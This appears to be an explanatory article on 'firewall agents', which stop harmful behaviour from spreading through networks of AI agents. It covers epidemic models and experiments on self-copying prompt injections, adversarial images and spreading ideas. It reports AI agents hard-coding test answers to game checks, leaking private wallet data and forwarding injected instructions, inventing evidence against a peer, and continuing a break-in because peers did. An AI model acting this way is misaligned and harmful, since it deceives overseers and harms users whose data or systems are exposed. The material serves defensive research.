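# Firewall agents: stopping harmful behaviour from spreading through networks of AI agents

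## What spreads between AI agents and what a firewall agent does

A firewall agent is an AI agent in a network of other agents that stops harmful content or behaviour that reaches it from spreading further. AI agents increasingly work in groups, reading one another's messages, files and code, so what one agent writes can change what the next one does. If one agent starts cheating on its task, or reads a web page containing a malicious instruction, its neighbours may pick up the habit or instruction and pass it on. A few agents that resist it might break such chains, much as vaccinated people slow an epidemic. Whether they do has to be tested by experiment, and most of the experiments date from 2024 or later.

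Much of the framework comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Spread falls mainly under two of them: network effects, where a small change in one agent or link alters the whole group, and multi-agent security, which includes attacks that cascade from agent to agent. In May 2025, Alex Mallen described another route in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. An AI that misbehaves only occasionally leaves a note in a memory that later copies of it read, and a rare disposition (a tendency to act, believe or frame matters in a certain way) becomes common. Mallen called the risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear example. The question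 became urgent in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some of the agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

### How one agent's output becomes another's input

An agent consists of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the result, and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as what separates an agent from a model that only answers a prompt.

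At each turn, the model's only input is its context, a single long text. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever set the agent up, followed by the task, incoming messages, the contents of opened files and the results of tools. It has a limited length and is lost when the session ends, so developers often give agents memory files, where an agent writes notes to read in later sessions.

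One agent's output can enter another's context through the tools and files they use to work together. In a fairly typical setup, used for one experiment in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), six coding agents took jobs from a common queue, worked on the same files, sent each other direct messages and kept notes in a file named MEMORY.md. The agents of the AI Village, a project that Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, share a group chat, email and Google Docs. Output can also spread through document retrieval, in which an agent searches a store of texts and copies the best matches into its context. The agent may retrieve a text that another agent filed last week, even if the two have never exchanged a message.

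Some channels exist by accident. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined public software for testing agents and found that the default settings of one package, mini-SWE-agent, put supposedly separate test runs on the same network. From inside one run, they could read a file they had placed in another. They supplied the address themselves and no model took part, so the probe shows that the channel existed but not whether an agent would have found it.

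All this text reaches the model in the same form, and the model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are data. Prompt injection means placing an instruction in material that an agent reads as data, such as a web page or a colleague's message, so that the agent carries it out. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or told it to refuse. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), trouble between agents starts when the receiver trusts a peer's message by default.

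### Four things that can spread

The most virus-like thing that spreads between agents is an instruction that includes an order to pass it on. In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), testers sent one to a single agent on a live internal platform, presented as a relay game. The agent was to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send it back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. Somebody normally has to write such an instruction, so this kind of spread nearly always starts with an attacker. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that one could also arise unplanned, though theirs came from an automated search that evolved prompts to spread.

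Behaviour can spread between agents without any instruction. One agent finds a shortcut, and another sees that it worked and copies it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) studied this for reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting the check's flaws instead of doing the task. Reward hacking can spread this way without an attacker if one agent cheats where others can see it.

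False beliefs can spread through deliberate lies or by accident. On Microsoft's platform, the testers got one agent to post an invented accusation against another, and 42 agents joined in with 299 comments, some of them making up further evidence. Facts can also be lost without anyone lying. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and answer factual questions about the originals after each round. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may well lose less. The experiment also measured the gradual loss of facts rather than the spread of a particular falsehood. To explain how a falsehood spreads, Reid and colleagues point to conformity bias, the tendency of models trained to be agreeable to move towards what the group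 seems to think instead of checking.

A biased framing is harder to identify, because every sentence in it may be true. The bias lies in what a summary puts first, which word it uses for a disputed thing, and whose reasons it leaves out. Hammond and colleagues worry that text may become slightly more biased each time it passes through a model, so that testing any single output would show little. They cite a rewriting experiment, much like their own, in which gender stereotypes grew stronger. This can also happen without an attacker, but if an attacker did use biased framing, fact-checkers would find nothing to correct.

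The four overlap in practice. For instance, the "mind viruses" of Papadopoulos and colleagues carry both an ideology and a drive to pass it on.

### Exposure, adoption, onward transmission

In a hypothetical case, six coding agents, A to F, are writing a program that reads dates. They share a repository, the common store of the project's code. Agent A cannot get its function past an automated test, so it opens the test, sees which answers the test expects, and writes a function that just returns those answers, which programmers call hard-coding. The test passes, but the program still cannot read a date.

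Agent B, stuck on a test of its own, opens A's file (exposure). B then uses the same trick in its own part of the program (adoption). Finally, B recommends the trick in the team's shared notes, which C, D and E will read when they next start work (onward transmission).

Any of these steps can fail on its own. C may never open the notes. D may read them and ignore the tip. E may use the trick once, in a scratch file that no other agent reads, which ends the chain. An agent can also transmit a behaviour without adopting it. If D's job is to summarise the notes for everyone, it can pass the tip along and never hard-code anything itself. Wu and colleagues base their account on a similar distinction between steps, and add that an agent that would rarely invent a forbidden shortcut may still follow one that looks like established work. A low rate of misconduct among agents tested alone is therefore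 weak evidence about how they will act alongside other agents. Whether a chain grows or dies out depends on how many further agents each infected agent infects on average, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number.

Studies count infection at different steps, so their percentages are hard to compare. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for advocacy of the idea in an agent's memory file. Microsoft's testers watched for agents that leaked data and forwarded the message, and Wu and colleagues scored forbidden actions the agent carried out.

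Similar behaviour among agents is also easy to mistake for contagion. Agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to make the same choice, good or bad, without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a run in which 18 of 30 agents, built on the same model and started at the same moment, gave a new branch of code the identical name, "mvp-game-loop". Anderson draws a related distinction between spread from agent to agent and spread from a shared environment, where something in a codebase or website affects every agent that reads it. An agent that guards the messages between peers would not prevent matching choices by similar agents or spread from a shared environment.

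### A state of context and files

In most of this research, the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, never change. If A and F run on the same model, their weights are identical. They differ because the text in A's context now includes a successful cheat and F's does not. Replacing A's session with a new one that has a clean system prompt removes the disposition, unless something in the files brings it back. This happened in experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where agents wrote the idea into their files and it persisted after their contexts were wiped. A disposition in the weights, by contrast, would be present in every session of every copy of the model, and only further training or a return to an earlier version would remove it.

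Content can move between a model's weights and the text that agents exchange. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered one agent's weights so that it treated a falsehood as knowledge, and the falsehood then reached other agents through ordinary conversation. Mallen notes that a developer might retrain a model every few days on recent code and conversations, so a line in a file could end up in the model's weights.

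Mallen's main worry is that a long-lived memory may slowly select for notes that serve long-term, influence-seeking aims, because only instances with such aims have a reason to write for their successors. An audit before release would miss this, since the model rarely misbehaves at that stage and no test can replay months of accumulated notes. However, the starting state was mostly sound, and the developer can nearly always go back to it. Redwood Research's post suggests deleting memory from time to time, keeping several separate memories, and having a copy of the model with no long-term memory watch the others, though that copy may lack the background it needs to recognise a bad act.

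A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* objects that selection among text notes should be weaker and more benign than selection in training, so note-keeping is very unlikely to produce power-seeking values if training has not. The commenter grants that this holds less well for a developer who fought such values hard in training and ignored them afterwards. The argument also implies that the faults most likely to spread are those that training has already brought out, such as cheating on tests.

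### What a firewall agent does

A firewall agent interrupts at least one of the three steps by refusing, filtering, warning, isolating or repairing.

The term "firewall" comes from computer networking, where it means a system that controls traffic between trusted and untrusted parts of a network according to set policies. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi et al., 2025) applies it to AI agents. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the design, one layer turns free-form requests into a fixed format, another withholds private data, and a third checks each planned action and corrects it. In simulated travel planning, this reduced leaks of private data from 70 per cent to under 2 per cent. That design protects one user's assistant from outsiders. A firewall agent in the sense used here works inside the group, judges content by its meaning, and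 can act on harm that has already got in, whereas a monitor would only report it. Unlike a traffic filter, a firewall agent is usually a language model with its own context, so the harmful behaviour it is meant to stop can spread to it too.

Researchers use different names for firewall agents and related defences. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes an "Inter-Agent Firewall" and describes it as a decentralised immune system. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) gives each agent a "personal firewall", and the agent may then ignore a bad message, break off contact or report the sender. *INFA-Guard* (2026) refers to guarding, *Cowpox* (2025) to immunity, and the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) to challengers and inspectors. The same word can also have different meanings. A "vaccine" in *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) can be a change to the model's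 internal representations that agents distribute to their peers, while other researchers use the word for a false memory of having handled an attack safely.

In the repository example, suppose F is the firewall agent. At a minimum, F can refuse to follow B's tip. When a test keeps failing, F reads the tip but still writes a working function. In a chain where each agent hears only from the one before it, F's refusal would protect every agent further along. In a shared repository, C, D and E read B's tip directly, so F's refusal helps only F and whoever builds on F's code.

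To filter, F has to check what an agent writes before the other agents read it. If every change to the shared code and notes needs F's approval, F can reject A's function and delete B's tip in time. The larger the group, the more F has to check. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* acknowledges that nobody has modelled how much delay its own scheme would add by checking every message, and that an attacker might spread a harmful request over several messages that each pass the check.

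F might instead warn the others that the tip is a cheat. They may still come across it, but the warning gives them a reason not to adopt it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune to their mind viruses. However, a system prompt carries the operator's authority, while F's warning is just another message from a peer. The warning also tells C, D and E about a shortcut they might never have thought of.

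Isolation is less selective. F removes A's and B's write access to the repository and blocks their messages. This protects the other agents from anything new A and B might spread, but the team also loses any honest work the two would have done. If F isolates an innocent agent by mistake, the team loses that agent's work without preventing any harm.

To repair the damage already done, F restores the last sound version of the code, deletes B's note, and restarts A and B with empty contexts. If the repair is incomplete, the trick can spread again. If F restarts the agents but misses the note, they will read it as soon as they begin. Deleting the note without restarting them leaves the trick in B's context, and B may write it down again. Even after a complete repair, A faces the same test it could not pass the first time.

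## What epidemic and influence models predict about containment

If F misses a note during a repair, the trick may infect one more agent or the whole team. Which is more likely depends on the reproduction number, R. When R is below 1, each generation of infections is on average smaller than the one before, and the chain dies out. When R is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it runs short of agents to infect. Epidemiologists and physicists developed most of the mathematics decades ago for diseases and computer viruses. It can be used to calculate fairly precisely how many firewall agents a network needs and where to put them, but several of its assumptions don't hold for AI agents.

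### How many agents have to resist

In the simplest version, R = k × p, where k is how many agents read each output from an infected agent and p is the chance that a reader adopts the content and passes it on. With six readers and a 30 per cent chance for each, R = 6 × 0.3 = 1.8.

Now suppose that a share g of the agents, chosen at random, resists perfectly. Only the remaining agents can be infected, so R falls to 1.8 × (1 − g). It reaches 1 when g = 1 − 1/1.8, or 44 per cent. If each resistant agent blocks only 80 per cent of attempts, the required share rises to 0.444/0.8, or 56 per cent. The number of resistant agents needed grows in proportion to the size of the network, so a network of a thousand agents would need at least 440 that resist perfectly.

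A filter on the messages can have the same effect. If it halves transmission, R drops to 0.9. Outbreaks still start, but they die out. Their average size, including the first agent, is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents. Making half of the agents resistant gives the same result. Outbreak sizes vary widely. If each agent has six readers, and each reader has a 15 per cent chance of being infected, the first agent infects nobody 38 per cent of the time, while a few outbreaks reach dozens of agents. Getting R well below 1 is worth the effort, because at R = 0.5 the average outbreak is only two agents.

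Even above the threshold, a chain of infection can die out by chance. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate the probability q that a chain started by one agent dies out, using the equation q = (1 − p + pq)^k. Each of the k readers either escapes infection, with probability 1 − p, or is infected and starts a chain that dies out, with probability pq. For six readers and p = 0.3, q is about 0.19, so about four chains in five keep spreading.

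Wang and Saxena then used published rates at which models obeyed instructions planted in what they read. The most resistant model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, obeyed 10.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, ten readers are enough to push R above 1, and with twenty readers the chance of an outbreak is 85 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 29.6 per cent, four readers are enough. Both models have since been superseded, and the rates are upper limits for p, since an agent may obey an instruction without passing it on. But the trade-off between p and the number of readers is the same for any model. A tenfold cut in p leaves R unchanged if the channel gains ten times as many readers, so a forum where every agent reads every post is very hard to protect by making the agents more resistant.

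A large deployment needs containment as well as prevention, because even rare deviations become likely over many decisions. Wu and colleagues give the chance of at least one spontaneous deviation in M independent decisions as 1 − (1 − p₀)^M, where p₀ is the probability that any one decision goes wrong. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one deviation is 63 per cent over 10,000 decisions and above 99 per cent over 50,000.

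### Recovery and time

R = k × p leaves out how long an agent stays infected. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, include it in a model of agents that chat in pairs, which they built to study how one malicious image might spread through a simulated population of up to a million. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer, in random pairs. An infected asker infects a clean answerer with probability β, and each infected agent recovers with probability γ. If r is the infected share, a pair consists of an infected asker and a clean answerer with probability r(1 − r). There is one pair for every two agents, so

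dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr.

While r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so the infection grows if β/2 is larger than γ. The infected share therefore falls to zero if β is at or below the threshold of 2γ, and otherwise settles at 1 − 2γ/β, whatever it was at the start. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, 75 per cent of the agents end up infected at any given time. Tripling the recovery rate γ to 0.3 lowers that to 25 per cent, and raising it to 0.4 ends the outbreak. Cutting β to 0.2 while keeping γ at 0.1 would also end it. Cowpox, one of the immunisation schemes, works partly on the recovery term, by letting a cure travel between agents along with the infection.

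The equation also gives the time available to respond. Early growth is exponential, so the number of rounds needed to infect most of a population rises only with the logarithm of its size. Gu and colleagues calculate that, with β = 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million, so defenders of the larger network have little extra time to protect a thousand times as many agents.

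Occasional cleaning by human operators looks like a weak defence in this kind of model. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of a self-copying attack, projected an R of 21 to 32 for a network where every agent has five active contacts per cycle and operators clear 5 per cent of infections per cycle. The study also considered operators who clear half of all infections every cycle, for which its formula still gives an R of 1.6 to 2.4, with 36 to 58 per cent of agents staying infected. To stop the spread, operators would have to clear roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of infections every cycle. These figures are extrapolated from success rates per contact, not measured in an outbreak, and they assume that every agent has the same number of contacts.

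### Mixed populations

Most networks contain agents with different models, roles and contacts. For these, Wu and colleagues use a next-generation matrix, a table with one row and one column for each type of agent. The entry for types a and b is the average number of type-b agents that one infected type-a agent infects:

K(a→b) = (λ/γ) × q.

Here, λ is how often output from an infected type-a agent reaches type-b agents, γ is the rate at which type-a agents recover or an operator contains them, and q is the chance that a type-b reader adopts the content (q no longer stands for extinction). R is the spectral radius of the matrix, the factor by which infections multiply per generation once the mix of infected types has stabilised.

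Suppose an infected coding agent infects, on average, 0.5 other coding agents and 1.5 reviewers, while an infected reviewer infects 0.8 coding agents and 0.2 other reviewers. Neither type could sustain an outbreak alone, but the infection can keep spreading by passing back and forth between them, and R is about 1.46. Now suppose a filter inspects only one of the four channels, from coding agents to reviewers, and stops 80 per cent of the infections there. Each infected coding agent then infects 0.3 reviewers instead of 1.5, and R falls to 0.86. An outbreak that begins with one coding agent now reaches about seven agents on average.

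*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits each entry into five factors: how often agents are in contact, how long an infected agent stays active, whether the content arrives, whether it succeeds, and whether it persists in durable storage. Different functions of a firewall agent act on different factors.

| Function | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Refusing | Chance of success, but only for the firewall agent itself |
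| Filtering | Chance that the content arrives |
| Warning | Chance of success for every agent that heeds the warning |
| Isolating | Contact rate, and the time an infected agent can spend infecting others |
| Repairing | Active lifetime and, if the repair covers the files, persistence |

The factors multiply, so a filter that halves delivery and a warning that halves adoption should together cut an entry to a quarter of its value. That holds only if the filter and the warning don't tend to fail on the same content. If a cheat looks enough like good engineering to pass the filter, agents may also adopt it despite the warning.

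### Why hubs matter

In many networks a few agents have far more links than the rest, such as an orchestrator that hands out tasks or a summariser whose digest everyone reads. A hub with ten times as many links as another agent is about ten times as likely to be exposed to the infection, and can then pass it to ten times as many others. Its contribution to spread therefore grows with the square of its number of links, or degree.

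In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani define the spreading rate as the rate at which infection crosses a link divided by the rate at which infected agents recover. On an uncorrelated network, where hubs link to one another no more than chance would predict, the infection persists if the spreading rate exceeds the mean degree divided by the mean of the squared degree.

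Suppose that in a network of 100,000 agents, 1 per cent are hubs with 100 links each and the rest have 4 links each. The mean degree is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. The mean squared degree is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 16 = 115.84, and most of it comes from the hubs. The threshold is 4.96/115.84, or about 0.04. If every agent had five links, it would be 0.2. The thousand hubs therefore let an infection persist when it is only about a fifth as contagious as it would otherwise need to be.

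Immunising the thousand hubs raises the threshold to about 0.3. The other agents still have 4 links each, but about a fifth of those links go to hubs, which can no longer catch the behaviour or pass it on. Immunising a thousand agents at random raises the threshold only from 0.0428 to 0.0433. Random immunisation would have to cover about 85 per cent of the network to reach 0.3.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found the same contrast in simulations. On a network where all nodes had similar numbers of connections, eradicating the infection required immunising about 38 per cent of nodes, and targeting the best-connected ones was no better than choosing at random. On a network with large hubs, targeted immunisation required about 16 per cent, while random immunisation had to cover effectively the entire network. In a simulation on a map of part of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, immunising a random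 quarter of the nodes cut the infected share by less than half.

Targeting requires a map of the links. A company that runs all the agents on its own platform can build one from its logs, but agents that belong to different owners have no common log. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham propose a method that needs no map, acquaintance immunisation, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. The defender picks agents at random, asks each to name one random contact, and immunises that contact. Hubs are named often because they appear on many contact lists. In the network of 100,000, a random agent is a hub 1 per cent of the time and a random contact is a hub about 20 per cent of the time. Asking 10,000 agents would find about 87 per cent of the hubs and mean immunising about 8.5 per cent of all agents. Across the hub-heavy networks that Cohen and colleagues studied,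 the share that had to be immunised to stop any epidemic fell from nearly everyone to about a quarter.

*Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) describes another method that uses only local information and performs almost as well as targeting with a full map of the network. When a full map is available, degree may not be the best way to choose which nodes to immunize. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes a strategy that splits the network into pieces of roughly equal size, which requires far fewer immune nodes than choosing them by rank.

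The degree formula treats links as two-way, but reading between AI agents often goes one way. An agent that thousands read but that reads only its owner's instructions will rarely catch harmful behaviour from a peer, and an agent that reads everything but writes for nobody cannot spread it. The hubs to protect first are therefore those that both read and write widely. According to the 2014 review, when links are one-way, vaccinating nodes in the core of the network, where every node can reach every other, lowers both the chance of a major epidemic and its size.

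In these models, an immune node neither adopts the infection nor passes it on. A summariser that passes on a cheat without adopting it is therefore not immune, and making it refuse to cheat achieves little unless it also filters the cheat out of its summaries.

### When one exposure is not enough

The calculations so far concern simple contagion, where one exposure can be enough and each further exposure is another independent chance. In 2007 the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy contrasted this with complex contagion, in which people adopt something only after several of their contacts have. They were describing demanding, risky or controversial behaviour, such as joining a protest. Among AI agents, an injected instruction probably spreads by simple contagion, since an agent can obey it after reading it once. An agent may adopt a habit of cheating or a slanted view only after seeing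 it in several peers, if it treats their agreement as evidence that the habit or view is acceptable.

A complex contagion, which spreads only through contact with more than one infected peer, differs most from a simple one when infection is rare. If an agent reads six peers chosen at random and 5 per cent of the network is infected, it has a 26 per cent chance of reading at least one infected peer but only a 3 per cent chance of reading two or more. At 30 per cent infected, the chances are 88 and 58 per cent. A complex contagion can therefore stall when it is rare but spread rapidly once it is common. R does not capture this tipping point because it measures what a single infected agent does.

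A complex contagion gets past that stage through clusters. In a team whose members all read each other, two early adopters are enough to give every colleague a second exposure. Centola and Macy argued that long ties, the single links between distant groups that speed up a simple contagion, do little for a complex one. One link delivers only one exposure, so a complex contagion needs a wider bridge of several links between the two groups.

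The best place for a firewall agent therefore depends on the type of contagion. For simple contagion, it is on hubs and on the lone links between teams. Complex contagion is unlikely to cross a lone link anyway, so a firewall agent would do more inside the team where the behaviour started, or among the parallel links of a wide bridge.

Concentrating firewall agents can also work better than spreading them out. Suppose an agent reads three peers and copies a trick once two of them use it. If one peer is resistant, the other two could still pass on the trick, but if two are resistant, the agent is safe. Under simple contagion, where a single exposure can be enough, the one remaining peer could still infect it.

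How urgently hubs need immunising depends on how agents respond to their peers. If agents respond to the share of their peers that has adopted a behaviour, a hub with 100 contacts holds out longer than an agent with four, because many more of its contacts have to adopt the behaviour first. Immunising the hub is then less urgent, though a hub that visibly holds out still gives each of its 100 neighbours one more peer that hasn't adopted the behaviour. If agents respond to the number of adopters, the hub is among the first to reach the threshold, and the case for protecting it is as strong as before.

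### Opinions and committed agents

Infection in these models is all or nothing, but an agent can hold a belief with more or less confidence and shift it a little at a time. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed in 1990 for groups of people, describes this kind of change. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied it to language-model agents. In every round, each agent forms its new view by blending three things:

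new view = a × first view + (1 − a) × [h × current view + (1 − h) × weighted average of its neighbours' views].

The anchor, a, is how strongly the agent holds on to its initial view. The inertia, h, is how slowly it moves from its current view. A committed agent never changes its view. A view can be a number from 0 (full confidence in the correct answer) to 1 (full confidence in the attacker's answer).

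Suppose ordinary agents have no anchor, so a = 0. Each gives a weight of 0.2 to one committed attacker, whose view stays at 1, and 0.8 to the other ordinary agents, who all start at 0. Their shared view x settles where x = 0.8x + 0.2, which gives x = 1, so the whole group ends up holding the attacker's view. Giving the attacker less weight only delays this, because the attacker influences the agents every round and they have no anchor to counter it. With no inertia, the group is 20 per cent of the way there after one round and 89 per cent after ten.

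If we add a committed honest agent that also has a weight of 0.2, the ordinary agents are left with 0.6. The equation becomes x = 0.6x + 0.2, and x settles at one half. More generally, the group's view settles at the attacker's weight divided by the combined weight of the attacker and the honest agent. To hold the group at 0.1, the honest agent would need nine times the attacker's weight. A firewall agent that only argues back can therefore reduce the attacker's influence but not eliminate it.

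Anchoring the ordinary agents helps more. If each gives its correct first view a weight of a = 0.3, and no honest agent is present, x settles at about 0.32, which is better than one half. With both anchoring and an honest agent, it settles at 0.24. Abedini and colleagues suggest strengthening the anchor with strict system prompts and checks against verified databases, and raising inertia by asking agents to reason through a peer's claim before accepting it. But an anchored agent also holds on to a wrong first view, and a group of such agents may never agree.

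An attacker's influence also depends on its position in the network. In a star network, all messages pass through a central agent, so if that agent is a committed attacker, the others receive messages only from it. Abedini and colleagues prove that a committed attacker has more influence there than in a fully connected group, and more in a fully connected group than at the edge of a star. The result holds whether or not the committed agent is lying, so a committed honest agent also has more influence at the centre. If agents weight all their peers equally, adding more agents shrinks an attacker's influence towards zero at the edge of a star or in a fully connected group, but not at the centre of a star.

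To test the model, Abedini and colleagues had groups of four, six or eight agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one attacker in each group defending a wrong answer. They used six language models. In groups of six, the attacker turned 65 per cent of the initially correct agents away from the right answer when it was at the centre of a star network, 33 per cent when every agent was connected to every other, and 24 per cent when it was at the edge of a star. The model had predicted this order. The fitted equation accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the question set. When the researchers fitted it to the earlier rounds only, it still accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in rounds eight to ten.

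This is good evidence that the equation describes such discussions, although the test somewhat favoured it. The researchers prompted agents to be more or less agreeable and persuasive, traits they took from the influence model itself. Views also tended to settle within ten rounds, which makes the last three rounds easier to predict. The equation is also limited because averaging can never produce a view outside the range that the group started with. It has no term for agents making up new evidence, as those on Microsoft's platform did against a falsely accused peer.

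### Where agents break the assumptions

Epidemic models usually treat a pathogen as the same from one host to the next, but agents rewrite what they pass on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied assistants that never message one another and are connected only by the documents their users exchange. The assistants summarised, paraphrased or dropped parts of an attack when they stored it in memory and again when they wrote the next document, so it weakened with every hop. The paper's main experiments avoided this by using an outside server to put a clean copy of the attack back into each document.

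If rewriting lowers an infection's R by a fifth at each hop, an outbreak that starts with R = 1.8 has R = 1.44 in the next generation, then 1.15, then 0.92. It infects about 15 agents on average before it ends, although its starting R suggested an epidemic. Mutation can also help an infection spread, because the rewordings that get copied most leave the most descendants. Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately used this kind of selection to evolve their mind viruses. An R measured over one hop may therefore be too high or too low for the tenth.

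Copies of one model fail on the same payloads. An average p of 0.3 might mean that every payload infects 30 per cent of readers, or that half of all payloads infect 60 per cent and the other half infect none. In the second case, R for a payload that works is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, and the network needs 72 per cent of its agents to be resistant rather than 44 per cent.

Shared weaknesses are worse in the firewall agents themselves. The 56 per cent figure is based on the assumption that each one misses a random fifth of attempts. If they all run on one model and miss the same fifth of payloads, the network has no protection against those payloads, however many firewall agents it contains. Mixing models helps, but the benefit is limited because different models can make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question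 wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

Files that reinfect cleaned agents remove the threshold. In the pairwise-chat equation, an infection with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.2 dies out. But if an old file also reinfects 2 per cent of the clean agents in each round, the infected share settles at about 15 per cent. Cleaning agents faster lowers that level but cannot bring it to zero while the file remains. For agents that load instructions when they start up, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends start-up files that no agent can change.

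Contacts between agents are not independent either. The six agents that read A's file probably read one another's files too. By the third generation, many readers of a newly infected file have already adopted the trick or turned it down, so R = k × p overstates how far a simple contagion will spread. For a complex contagion, the same overlap provides the repeated exposures needed to spread. Wu and colleagues conclude that R must be measured in a running group of agents and cannot be determined from tests of a single handoff, including their own.

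Wang and Saxena point out that some harm spreads without infecting the agents that pass it on. When a compromised trading agent sells and the price falls, other agents see the lower price and sell for sound reasons. They have adopted nothing that a firewall agent could refuse or repair. Only a limit on the channel, such as a trading halt, would interrupt the spread.

Few studies have directly compared epidemic curves with the behaviour of language-model agents. *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) did so using a simulated crowd. A language model controlled the emotions and expressions of 24 figures leaving a building for a safe assembly area, and one figure started out panicked. Over 20 three-minute runs, the share of alarmed figures rose on average from 5 per cent to 47 per cent within 20 seconds, then fell as the crowd reached safety and levelled off at about 22 per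 cent.

Durupinar fitted two standard models. In SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible), agents that recover can catch the infection again, as in the pairwise-chat equation. In SIR (susceptible–infected–recovered), they stay immune. SIS fitted better, with a typical error of 7.6 percentage points compared with 12.8 for SIR, but neither model reproduced both the rise and the later decline with a single set of rates. This is likely because the surroundings changed, and an alarmed neighbour has less influence in an assembly area than in a corridor.

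Durupinar also tested for complex contagion by letting transmission rise more than proportionally with the share of the crowd that was alarmed. This did not improve the fit, so there was no sign that alarm needed a critical mass to spread. However, the test used the average of all the runs, which could hide a tipping point, because individual runs ended with between 0 and 76 per cent of the crowd alarmed.

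Fear spreading through a simulated building is very different from cheating in a code repository, but the failure of the curves matters in practice. In an SIS model, a steady level of 47 per cent corresponds to an R of about 1.9, and 22 per cent to about 1.3. Someone who mistook the early peak for the steady level would have concluded that 47 per cent of the crowd had to be resistant to stop the spread, when the later plateau implied 22 per cent.

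## Experiments with self-copying prompts and ideas

Every threshold in the epidemic models depends on p, the chance that an agent adopts what it reads and passes it on. Researchers measure something close to p by planting self-copying content in one agent and counting how many others take it up. Similar payloads can infect most of the agents that read them or none, depending on the model, which file holds the content and a few sentences in the system prompt.

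### Early demonstrations

Gu and colleagues used a single image to spread harmful behaviour between simulated agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that reads pictures as well as text, and each kept an album of recent pictures. In every chat, the agent asking the question searched its album for the picture that best fitted its plans and sent it with the question. The answering agent replied and added the picture to its own album. The researchers adjusted one picture, too slightly for a person to notice, until the search chose it for almost any plan and it made both agents in the chat write a harmful sentence fixed in advance. An agent counted as infected only if it wrote that sentence word for word.

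In a group of 256 agents that started with one carrier, about 90 per cent had written the sentence by round 16, and nearly all had by round 24. An attacker who jailbroke one new agent per round would have reached only an eighth of the group after 32 rounds. Instructions to spread a harmful message, given as text or written inside a picture, infected no agents. The run with a million agents began with 1,024 carriers instead of one, to save computing time, and reached almost every agent before round 32.

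When the album held two pictures instead of ten, older pictures dropped out sooner and agents recovered faster. In one setting, this cut the share of agents writing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 78 to 54 per cent. Mixing two models did not help, at least against a picture tuned on both. Some weaker pictures spread through the albums while most of their carriers stopped writing the exact sentence, so a guard that looked only for that sentence would have missed those carriers. Gu and colleagues left a practical defence as an open problem, which the Cowpox paper later took up.

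Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, obtained a similar effect with text. The first agent in a chain reads a document containing a hidden instruction. The instruction tells the agent to copy it into the message for the next agent, so it reaches agents that never saw the document. Their proposed defence, LLM tagging, labels each message as coming from another agent, not the user. Labelling did little by itself, since an agent that knows who sent a message must still decide whether to obey it. Combined with existing safeguards against injected instructions, it reduced the spread substantially.

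### Persuasion in a coding team

In the picture experiment, software copied the payload from album to album, so no agent had to decide to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that earlier self-spreading attacks often relied on memory systems of this kind, which store whatever arrives word for word. They studied whether an agent can use ordinary messages alone to persuade others to adopt an idea and spread it. Agents that receive such messages can also refuse, ask questions or warn other agents, so these experiments are much more informative about firewall agents than the picture experiment.

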